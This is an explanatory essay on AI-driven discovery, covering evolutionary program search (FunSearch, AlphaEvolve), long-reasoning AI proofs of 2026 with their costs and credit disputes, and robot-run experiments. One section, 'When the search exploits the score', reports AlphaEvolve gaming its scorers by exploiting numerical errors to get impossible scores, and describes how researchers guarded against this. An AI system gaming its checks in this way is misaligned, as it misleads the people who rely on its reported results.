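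The system stores programs in separate groups called islands, so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. The language model, Codey, was not trained on these problems. It generated on the order of a million programs to reach the results.

### Why keeping each gain matters

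Suppose a record-breaking program differs from the starting program by ten improvements, and the model has a one in a thousand chance of proposing each. The chance that one proposal contains all ten is one in 10^30. At a million proposals per second, the expected wait would be more than two million times the age of the universe.

If the evaluator detects each improvement and the system keeps it, finding all ten takes about 10,000 proposals, or about 1,000 each. If the improvements can come in any order, about 2,900 proposals are enough, because each proposal can supply any improvement that is still missing.

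This only works if each improvement raises the score by itself. If two of the ten help only in combination, the model has to propose both at once, which takes about a million proposals. Storing a variety of programs helps, because a stored program may already contain one of the two improvements.

A score that gives partial credit also helps. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, give the example of arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Scoring the distances between cylinders, rather than counting how many touch, made the search faster and more successful because near misses earned some credit.

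The arithmetic is also relevant to whether a model "already had" an answer. In this example, no practical number of samples from the starting prompt would produce the final program, but each step toward it is easy to sample.

### What FunSearch found

The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded.

FunSearch also improved a lower bound on the cap set capacity, which describes how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. It first raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184, using a related structure in 12 dimensions called an admissible set. When the researchers read the winning program, they noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry.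 That made larger cases manageable and raised the bound to 2.2202, so about four-fifths of the total gain came after people had spotted the symmetry. The result was the largest improvement in 20 years, although the bound is still far below the best upper bound of 2.756.

FunSearch also produced a more practical result, a program for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A standard rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. On simulated data with 100,000 items, this rule exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.79%, while FunSearch's program exceeded it by 0.03%. The program uses the fullest bin only if the item fits very tightly. Otherwise, it picks a bin that will have more space left over, which avoids small gaps that are unlikely to be filled.

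### AlphaEvolve's records

AlphaEvolve uses stronger models than FunSearch did and can rewrite whole files of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) ran it with a fast Gemini model that generated many ideas and a more capable one that occasionally generated better ones. It needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions.

Often the model writes a program to search for a solution rather than proposing one itself. The program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow call to the model can lead to millions of quick attempts.

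AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve reached its method after 15 successive changes to its starting program. Earlier methods with fewer than 49 multiplications either worked only in a number system where 1 + 1 = 0 or could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

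Across 54 combinations of matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14, matched it for 38 and fell short for 2. On a separate set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it improved on the best known construction in about 20% of cases and matched it in about 75%. Many of the matched constructions may already be the best possible.

Georgiev and colleagues then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of which overlapped with the earlier set. They summarize the results in words: it matched the best known solutions in most cases, improved on them in several, and failed to match them in others. These are some of AlphaEvolve's improvements from the two papers:

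| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
| Difference bases, upper bound (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.961 |

Some of the gains are tiny, and an expert with ordinary numerical methods could probably have matched some of them. But each problem took unusually little work to set up, typically a few hours at most.

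In one case, AI systems also supplied the proof. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for sets that contain a line in every direction in three-dimensional space over a finite number system. Deep Think, a Gemini reasoning system, proved that the construction worked and derived a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

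The four-dimensional construction also shows how hard it is to say where a result came from. It closely resembled one in an earlier paper that the researchers had not given to AlphaEvolve. The search may have rediscovered the idea, or Gemini's training data may have included it.

### Later systems

Other researchers soon beat some of these records. One example is the bound for the second autocorrelation inequality, which concerns how flat a certain combination of a function with itself can be. AlphaEvolve first raised the bound to 0.8962, and Boyer and Li then raised it to 0.9016 with conventional gradient-based methods. When Georgiev and colleagues later ran AlphaEvolve for longer, it also found gradient methods and reached 0.961.

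*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) raised the bound again, to 0.96258. Instead of one large program, the model writes three small routines, one to create a starting solution, one to improve it, and one to disturb it so that the search can escape a dead end. A person scaled up the evolved program to reach the 0.96258 bound. The system also found new best packings of 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons inside a larger hexagon.

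These searches have become cheap and widely available. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new circle-packing records at a total cost of $28.

The systems of 2026 are hard to rank because they work on different problems, but the most impressive results involve formal proofs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had considered theorem proving a poor fit for FunSearch because it was unclear how to score an unfinished proof. In October 2026, SMC España's *Diseñan AlphaProof Nexus, una nueva herramienta de IA para abordar demostraciones matemáticas* reported on AlphaProof Nexus, a new DeepMind system that searches for proofs and verifies them. It solved nine of 353 Erdős problems. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov,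 Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes using teams of agents with formal verification to improve quantum algorithms for modeling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers can estimate how much each part of a system contributes by removing it, which they call an ablation. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* does this for an admissible set in 15 dimensions, whose full size is 3,003 vectors. The researchers ran each version of FunSearch five times:

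| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 2 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island instead of several | 0 |
| No stored population: the model always sees the starting program | 0 |
| No skeleton: the model has to write code that lists the vectors in order | 0 |
| Weaker language model (StarCoder) | 0 |
| Random code changes instead of a language model | 0 |

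The counts alone are weak evidence, because a version that succeeds in 40% of runs would still fail five in a row about 8% of the time. But the average set sizes show that the stored population and the skeleton were particularly important.

The language model was essential too, but it did not have to be the best one. With StarCoder, FunSearch still found sets large enough to beat the previous record for the cap set capacity. When random changes replaced the language model, no run came within 240 vectors of the full set, even after more than 50 million programs. The researchers had tuned these changes to make FunSearch's best programs reachable, and kept finding operations they had left out. A language model has learned from human programmers which changes are likely to make sense, so nobody has to list them in advance. Still, random changes did better than the researchers expected, which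 suggests that selection and the skeleton also contribute a lot.

AlphaEvolve's ablations gave similar results. Novikov and colleagues compared versions with the same computing budget on matrix multiplication and on the problem of touching spheres. Results got worse when the model was always given the starting program, and when its prompts lacked information about the problem. On matrix multiplication, they also got worse with only a small model. The equal budgets make this a fairer test than FunSearch's, which compared versions by the number of programs they generated. That count ignores the fact that a prompt takes more computation to process when it includes earlier programs, because it is longer. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for the measure in its title.

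All of these experiments kept the scorer. Even the versions without a stored population used it to pick the best program at the end, so the experiments show the value of feedback during the search but not the full value of scoring. Singh (2026) compared repeated search with asking a model once, using a separate system also called *CodeEvolve*. Search produced the faster code for five of seven slow functions in a large business program.

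A strong model may need a less elaborate search procedure around it. The circle-packing system keeps only its current best program and a history of its attempts, uses no islands, and calls the model once per round. But nobody has compared it with a version that keeps a population, so we don't know whether a population would have helped.

Georgiev and colleagues found that the best choice of model depends on the problem. On one of the easier problems, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token, so it beat the old record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Adding some calls to a cheap model sometimes worked better than using only the best model, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions were more varied.

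People also contributed a great deal. Difference bases are sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number up to some limit. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record for them until the researchers gave it code for a classical construction. On another problem, its constructions were poor until the researchers told it how small a set was possible, without explaining how to build one. It then immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched the best known size. The hint contained very little mathematics but was enough to direct the search, so the model must already have been able to write the necessary code.

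Subject experts always got better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that scientists spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions, so the few hours of preparation in the mathematical tests may not be typical of other fields.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find. This partly supports the elicitation reading, since the ideas mostly came from human text. But the model did not contain the results in any practical sense, because finding the right combination took thousands or millions of scored attempts.

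### Where the new knowledge ends up

A successful search leaves the language model unchanged. The new knowledge is in the winning program, the object it produces, and the log of scored attempts. If someone deleted all of these, a new FunSearch run on the eight-dimensional cap set problem would have about a 3% chance of finding the 512-point set again, based on the earlier runs.

AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, trained its network on the results of its searches. Novikov and colleagues say that a natural next step is to distill AlphaEvolve's discoveries into the next base model. *PACEvolve* (2026) lists several systems that already combine evolution with learning, including TTT-Discover.

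Knowledge in a program can be easier for a person to use than knowledge in a network's weights. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers that fits in a few lines of code and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google preferred the rule to a neural network trained with RL partly because engineers could read it, predict what it would do and fix it.

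Other results are much less readable. AlphaEvolve's record for the second autocorrelation inequality is a function with 50,000 steps, so irregular that it is hard to plot. A computer can check that the function beats the old bound, but people can learn little from it about why it does. Georgiev and colleagues got more general and readable programs by asking for a single program that worked for problems of every size, and by showing the model good solutions only for small cases.

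### When the search exploits the score

A long search is likely to find any flaw in its scoring program. If one proposal in 100,000 exploits a bug, a search with a million proposals will exploit it about ten times. The system will then keep those proposals and build on them, because they have the highest scores.

Georgiev and colleagues encountered this on the first problem they tried, which was to find a function with certain properties. Their scorer estimated integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always produced a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the estimate to get an impossibly high score. If they tried again, they would allow only functions made of a fixed number of flat steps, a restriction that had worked well on similar problems. In other experiments, the search exploited scorers that checked a condition only approximately or relied on a cheap language model's answers.

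Impossible scores are easy to notice, but a smaller error could pass for a real record. In the matrix multiplication experiments, the researchers avoided this by rounding every number in a proposed method to the nearest multiple of 0.5 before checking it, so that small numerical errors could not affect the result. For the touching spheres, they accepted a tiny overlap during the search, then proved that an exact arrangement existed.

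Even with a perfect scorer, this kind of search could not solve some problems. AlphaEvolve searches for examples, so it can show that 593 spheres fit around a central one in 11 dimensions, but it cannot prove that no more would fit. The best proven upper limit is 868. Georgiev and colleagues also doubt that AlphaEvolve is the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea. A model working on such a problem may have to reason for a long time before it has anything to score.

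## Long reasoning at inference time and the mathematics solved in 2026

Many of the major AI proofs of 2026 came from general-purpose language models that reasoned about a problem for hours or days, alone or in groups. These proofs show that long reasoning can produce knowledge nobody had before. The source of the ideas is much less clear, because the companies have said little about how they trained the models.

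### Long chains, parallel attempts and teams

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, which limits what it can work out if it has to answer at once. If it writes out intermediate steps first, each new token can build on everything written so far, and a million-token derivation gets far more computation than an immediate answer. When RL rewards chains of reasoning that end in correct answers, it also strengthens the habits that helped produce them, such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach.

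These habits matter more as proofs get longer. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. It would finish the proof correctly about once in 23,000 attempts. If it also corrected 95% of its mistakes, it would succeed about 61% of the time.

In tests on *HARP* (2024), a collection of competition problems, models already used more computation on harder problems. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad by reasoning for hours in ordinary text, without code or mathematical software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI said it had used RL to build the model as a general reasoning system and had not trained it specifically for the Olympiad.

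Developers can also start many attempts and keep any that succeed, although the attempts tend to fail on the same problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard problems. Each run solved six, and together they solved eight different problems. If the problems had been equally hard and the runs independent, the combined total would have been about eleven. Someone also has to pick out the correct attempts, which is easier in mathematics than in most subjects because Lean can check a finished proof.

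Agents that share intermediate results can do better, for the same reason that FunSearch gains from keeping each improvement. If one agent proves a lemma and passes it on, the others can build on it without finding it themselves. But no program scores a lemma's usefulness, so the agents have to judge it, and a wrong lemma could mislead the whole group.

### The unit distance counterexample

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

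vzocca writes in *A Discovery by Accident?* that every technique in the proof already existed, and that the model's only original contribution was to combine them in a way nobody had tried. Few mathematicians had looked for a counterexample, and those who had looked had little reason to follow such a long and tedious path without some sign that it would work. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman says that AIs can try all known methods and also "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians", which suggests that the model mainly contributed persistence.

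An amateur used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old math problem. People who had worked on the problem all began with the same standard moves. ChatGPT instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply, as Terence Tao explains in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Tao also says that the raw proof was poor and that an expert had to sift through it to understand its argument.

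It is often unclear how much computation such results took. Epoch AI notes that the most impressive solutions to Erdős problems have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they obtained them.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inward and stretches until the flow breaks down, although the fluid's energy stays finite.

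OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company put groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and some easier questions on September 1, after hearing rumors that two of the prize problems had been solved. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. About 100 agents then solved one of the easier questions in roughly 50 hours, showing that flows governed by the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down without any outside force.

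OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents from the other Millennium Prize Problems, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a newer version of the model that became available during the run. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass the best insights from each group to the others. The successful group of about 10,000 agents had a proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

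The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. That is about 13 million tokens per agent and one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have used most of their tokens on their own reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026) calculates in a blog post that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

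People chose the problems, recognized that the Euler result mattered, and directed the exchange of ideas, while the agents apparently worked out the mathematics. The agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet, so some of the ideas may have come from papers they found during the run rather than from training.

### The dispute over Buckmaster and Alpöge's work

The rumor that prompted OpenAI's effort concerned two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex extensively, and had a breakthrough on August 15, when they showed that the Euler equations can break down if an outside force acts on the fluid.

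Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI began considering outside forces, an often-ignored part of the prize problem, only after learning of this work. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumors about the proof's origins and said the model had solved the Euler problem independently by totally different means. The magazine adds that the full Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. That similarity does not show copying, since the official problem already includes versions with an outside force and OpenAI says it assigned those versions to agents.

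Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions, which contained all the drafts for the project. In the statement that Willison quotes, he says OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked again about training. OpenAI says in its published account that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. The company also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

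Even a rumor without details can help, because it indicates that a problem is solvable with current methods. That makes it easier to justify spending millions of dollars on one that has been open for decades. Buckmaster and Alpöge could therefore have contributed to the proof even if no agent or training run used their drafts.

### How many results OpenAI released in October

Reports of the October 6 release give several different totals, mostly because they count different things. The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* gives the number of papers, 722. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) explains that these manuscripts form 372 sets of related results, and that a set can include a main finding, supporting arguments or alternative proofs. Leech and colleagues give percentages for the 372 problems, which work out to these approximate numbers:

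| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 |
| Manuscripts | 722 |
| Sets of related results | 372 |
| Problems fully solved | about 234 |
| Problems solved only in special cases | about 100 |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate by October 10 | about 156 |

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gives the total as 377. That figure may come from a later version of the collection or from a slightly different way of grouping the papers. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so any exact total will probably change.

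OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems it attempted and full solutions for about 6%. These rates depend heavily on which problems it chose. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier announcement. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten results it released in August, a rate of about 2%.

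Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement, so the AI models did more than find odd exceptions that people had not bothered to look for.

### What three hours of thinking covers

OpenAI's average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking covers only the published results and excludes the computation used on problems the model failed to solve. If every attempt took the same time, 4,000 attempts would total about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each published result and 51 for each full solution. The true figures could be higher or lower, since a failed attempt might run to a time limit or end early.

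The same caution applies to the August release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. If the rumor about 500 problems is right and failures cost as much as successes, the whole effort would have cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per solution.

The hardest results could also have taken far longer than the average, since a single 400-hour result would raise the October average by only about one hour. OpenAI says that its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed much more than three hours.

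Even so, most of the October results took far fewer tokens than Navier–Stokes. If each of the 4,000 attempts had used 20 million tokens, the top of Leech and colleagues' range, the total would have been 80 billion, less than the agents used on Navier–Stokes alone. A typical October result used about as many tokens as one of the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents.

The difference has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI was still training the model in September, so it may have become better at mathematics. The October problems may also have been easier for it, since OpenAI published the 9% that it solved. To separate these explanations, OpenAI could give both versions the same problems and the same amount of computation.

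The low cost suggests that the model needed relatively little search to solve these problems after training. That is compatible with the elicitation reading, but it doesn't show which stage of training made the model so capable. The model's reliability is also unclear. A success rate of 9% could mean that it solves 9% of the problems every time, or that it has a 9% chance of solving each one. Repeated attempts at the same problems would show which is closer to the truth.

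### A synthesis of old ideas and a strange new code

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, both in the October release, are probably the best pair to examine for whether AI proofs contain new ideas.

The Riemann zeta function's zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip with real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the center line, at 1/2. Until 2026 mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing sliver at each edge. The quasi-Riemann proof shows that none have a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

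Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine that the proof is "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", although mathematicians had expected such a result to require new concepts. The proof relies partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł pioneered. According to Leech and colleagues, the 199-page paper proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes and similar numbers), but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

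Dana Moshkovitz reacted very differently to the Unique Games proof. In messages that Aaronson published, she described its code as "some crazy recursive construction" and said it was neither the long code nor the short code, the standard choices in this area. She still suspected that there might be a proof using a more natural code.

The two judgments are hard to compare because Dunn spoke after number theorists had worked through the proof, while Moshkovitz wrote on the night of the release, about a paper she found almost impossible to read without AI help. As people come to understand the code, they may recognize its parts. Recursive constructions often repeat a familiar operation, and the result can still look alien as a whole. People had also been making progress. Quanta Magazine reports that three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result when they heard rumors of the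 AI proof.

Recombining known ideas may have been harder here than finding new constructions, since the quasi-Riemann synthesis needed a special procedure and most of the other results, probably including Unique Games, came from a single prompt. Recombination can take enormous work when there are many possible combinations and only one succeeds.

Neither proof looks like recall, and another AI result is even harder to explain that way. Quanta Magazine describes how an AI found a mathematical object that, according to an influential 1996 paper, could not exist. A model that only repeated what experts had written would have repeated the paper's mistake.

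### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which dates from the late 2000s. The conjecture concerns polynomials that take a string of bits and return a number between 0 and 1. A bit's influence measures how much the output changes, on average, when that bit flips. The conjecture says that if the polynomial has degree d and its output varies enough, then some bit has an influence of at least one over a fixed power of d, no matter how many bits there are. PSI's proof gives a lower bound of roughly 1/d^6.

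The result implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary computer can look for an influential bit, read it, and repeat until no influential bits remain. By then the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer can tell roughly how likely the quantum algorithm is to answer yes.

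PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that the company's research system found the proof using copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026) that the complete proof came on the third day of the run and that the system later improved it twice. AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean proof. David Turturean, who built the research system, reviewed the paper and took responsibility for its correctness.

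Researchers had already proved special cases of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, some only months earlier. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks it very likely that people would have proved the full conjecture given some more years. Two days after the announcement, human experts had understood the proof and written an exposition, so the proof was apparently much easier to follow than the Unique Games paper.

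Aaronson does not know how much PSI's system contributed and how much the Anthropic model did. He was surprised that the conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release, because he assumes OpenAI tried it. If OpenAI did try it, PSI's system may have added something important, or Anthropic's model may have been better suited to this problem. Running the same model without PSI's system would help show which explanation is right.

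### The Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician steering

News came on November 20 that Alpöge and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalization of it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. The Lean community has since verified it. The total computation used is not public.

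*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work on the proof, in more detail than is available for most AI proofs. Alpöge had them both work on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, one of which was already new. He then guided the work to the right analogous situation for the real problem. From that point on, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

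He gives one example. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, which behave much like ordinary numbers but are easier to handle. Stepanov's proof uses a function that vanishes to a high order, meaning that it and many of its derivatives are zero at the same points. This is hard to imitate with whole numbers because there is no obvious way to differentiate them. Ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to consider a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would play the role of one order of vanishing. Alpöge says fellow mathematicians will "fall out of their chairs" at the length Claude suggested, which was √X for a sum over numbers up to X.

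In this proof, a human chose the direction, the method descends from Stepanov's, and Claude contributed steps that astonished an expert. Alpöge says there were tens of such steps. This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude, so it would be useful to see the transcripts. His guidance clearly mattered, so the proof is poor evidence of what Claude would have done alone.

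The work also built on other AI results. Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement on October 6 about a "Stepanov determinant" and ends with the generalized proof on November 16. Earlier in 2026, Claude had improved a bound in a related problem after trying 650 failed ideas and having 60 other copies of itself do the checking. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that he did not see how those approaches could lead to the Riemann hypothesis itself. The approach that worked used other ideas, some of which may not have been in any human text at the start of the year.

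On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This means that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined much like the determinant of a grid of numbers. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the circuit's size for an n-by-n grid must grow at least as fast as exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) in Anthropic's proof and exp(c (log n)^(5/4)) in OpenAI's, for some positive constant c. Both bounds grow faster than any power of n, and Anthropic's is stronger.

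Two companies proved the same long-open conjecture on the same day, which makes it less likely that the result depended on one company's private data or training method. The two proofs could still have a common source, because both models had presumably learned from much of the same mathematical literature and each company could read what the other had already published.

### What the proofs cannot show

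There is no public information on how often the base models could have found these proofs, so the proofs do not settle whether RL elicits abilities the base models already had or creates new ones. A base model might have found some of the October proofs in a thousand attempts, or none of them in a billion. OpenAI has also not disclosed what text, problems or earlier AI results it used to train the model, so a technique that looks original could have come from the training data.

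Records of the models' reasoning would help show whether a model reached an idea by trying many alternatives or proposed it almost immediately, but OpenAI released prompts and summaries for only ten of the October results. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces", because they compress what the model wrote. A summary may leave out the failed approaches that would distinguish the two cases.

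OpenAI came somewhat closer to a useful comparison when it tested successive versions of a model, during its training, on First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians had assembled to test AI systems. But its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, and for some problems they chose the best of several answers by hand. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. If a later version did better, the extra training might not be the only reason.

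A better experiment would give the base model, several intermediate versions and the final model the same problems, with the same token budget and no internet access. Testing one model 100 times on each of the 372 October problems would take 37,200 attempts and cost $3.7 million to $37 million, at Leech and colleagues' estimate of $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI spent a comparable amount on Navier–Stokes, so the experiment is feasible, but outside researchers cannot run it because they do not have the models.

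## Experiments run in a loop by AI systems

Enough reasoning can uncover any proof that follows from known axioms, but it may not reveal the yield of a chemical reaction, which can depend on facts nobody has measured, such as how an enzyme behaves in a particular mixture of salts. A model that has read the literature can sometimes forecast the result better than an expert, but checking the forecast still requires running the reaction. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) makes the similar point that people can often evaluate ideas in mathematics and physics without physical experiments, but progress in biology depends on the lab.

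### Choosing which experiment to run

In a closed-loop experiment, an AI system starts with some hypotheses and designs a test whose result depends on which of them is true. A robot carries out the test, and instruments measure the result. The system then uses this measurement, which serves as a kind of verifier, to revise its hypotheses and design the next test.

Some loops use a simulation instead of a robot, which is usually faster. But a simulation only works out the consequences of equations people have already written down. In that respect it is closer to a proof than to a physical experiment, and it cannot show that the equations are wrong.

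The standard measure of how much a test is likely to teach is its expected information gain:

EIG(e) = H(P) − Σ P(o | e) H(P_o)

Here e is the experiment, P is the current set of probabilities for the hypotheses, and P_o is the revised set after outcome o. The sum covers every possible outcome. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: H(P) = −Σ P(h) log₂ P(h), summed over the hypotheses h.

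Suppose exactly one of eight bottles of a reagent is contaminated, and each is equally likely to be the one. The entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A chemist mixes samples from four of the bottles and tests the mixture. Either result leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of entropy, so the test provides 1 bit of information. A second test, on two of the remaining four, leaves two candidates, and a third identifies the contaminated bottle. Testing a single bottle first would provide only 0.54 bits, and checking the bottles one at a time would take 4.4 tests on average.

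The chemist could also run all three tests at once. If the bottles have the binary numbers 000 to 111, the first test mixes the four whose first digit is 1, the second the four whose second digit is 1, and the third the four whose third digit is 1. Writing 1 for each positive result and 0 for each negative one, in order, gives the number of the contaminated bottle. This helps when a lab can run many reactions in parallel but each one takes a day.

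Noise makes every test less informative. If each test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, its expected information gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53, and three tests identify the right bottle only 73% of the time. Repeating each test three times and taking the majority result raises that figure to 92%, but requires nine tests.

The formula assumes that the system has already worked out every logical consequence of what it knows. Such a system would learn nothing from a proof but could still learn from a measurement. Real systems are very far from this ideal, so they can learn a great deal from long reasoning as well as from experiments.

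### The robot scientist Adam

In 2004 Ross King and colleagues reported on a robot that rediscovered the functions of known yeast genes. It chose experiments by weighing what each would reveal against its cost. This method cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

Their next robot, Adam, looked for unknown gene functions. Biologists knew that certain reactions in yeast required enzymes, but not which genes encoded them. If a gene in another species encoded a similar enzyme, Adam proposed that the matching yeast gene did the same job. It then grew yeast strains that lacked the gene, with and without relevant nutrients, and compared their growth with that of normal yeast.

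King and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2009 that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Its results supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence, and the researchers confirmed some of its conclusions by hand. For six other hypotheses, the researchers later found strong evidence already in the literature, which Adam had missed because its database was incomplete.

The hypotheses came from known biology, but only the growth measurements could show which of the new ones were supported. Adam's six rediscoveries also show that a loop can produce a correct result and wrongly label it as new.

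### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic materials from powders. Its software proposes a recipe, and robots mix the ingredients and heat them in a furnace. An X-ray instrument records a pattern that depends on the sample's crystal structure, and machine-learning software uses it to estimate how much of the target material the sample contains. If it contains too little, the system proposes another recipe.

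In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the 41 as novel. It had tried 355 recipes. It made most of the compounds, 35 of the 41, with recipes from models trained on published syntheses. It made the other six by learning from its own failed attempts.

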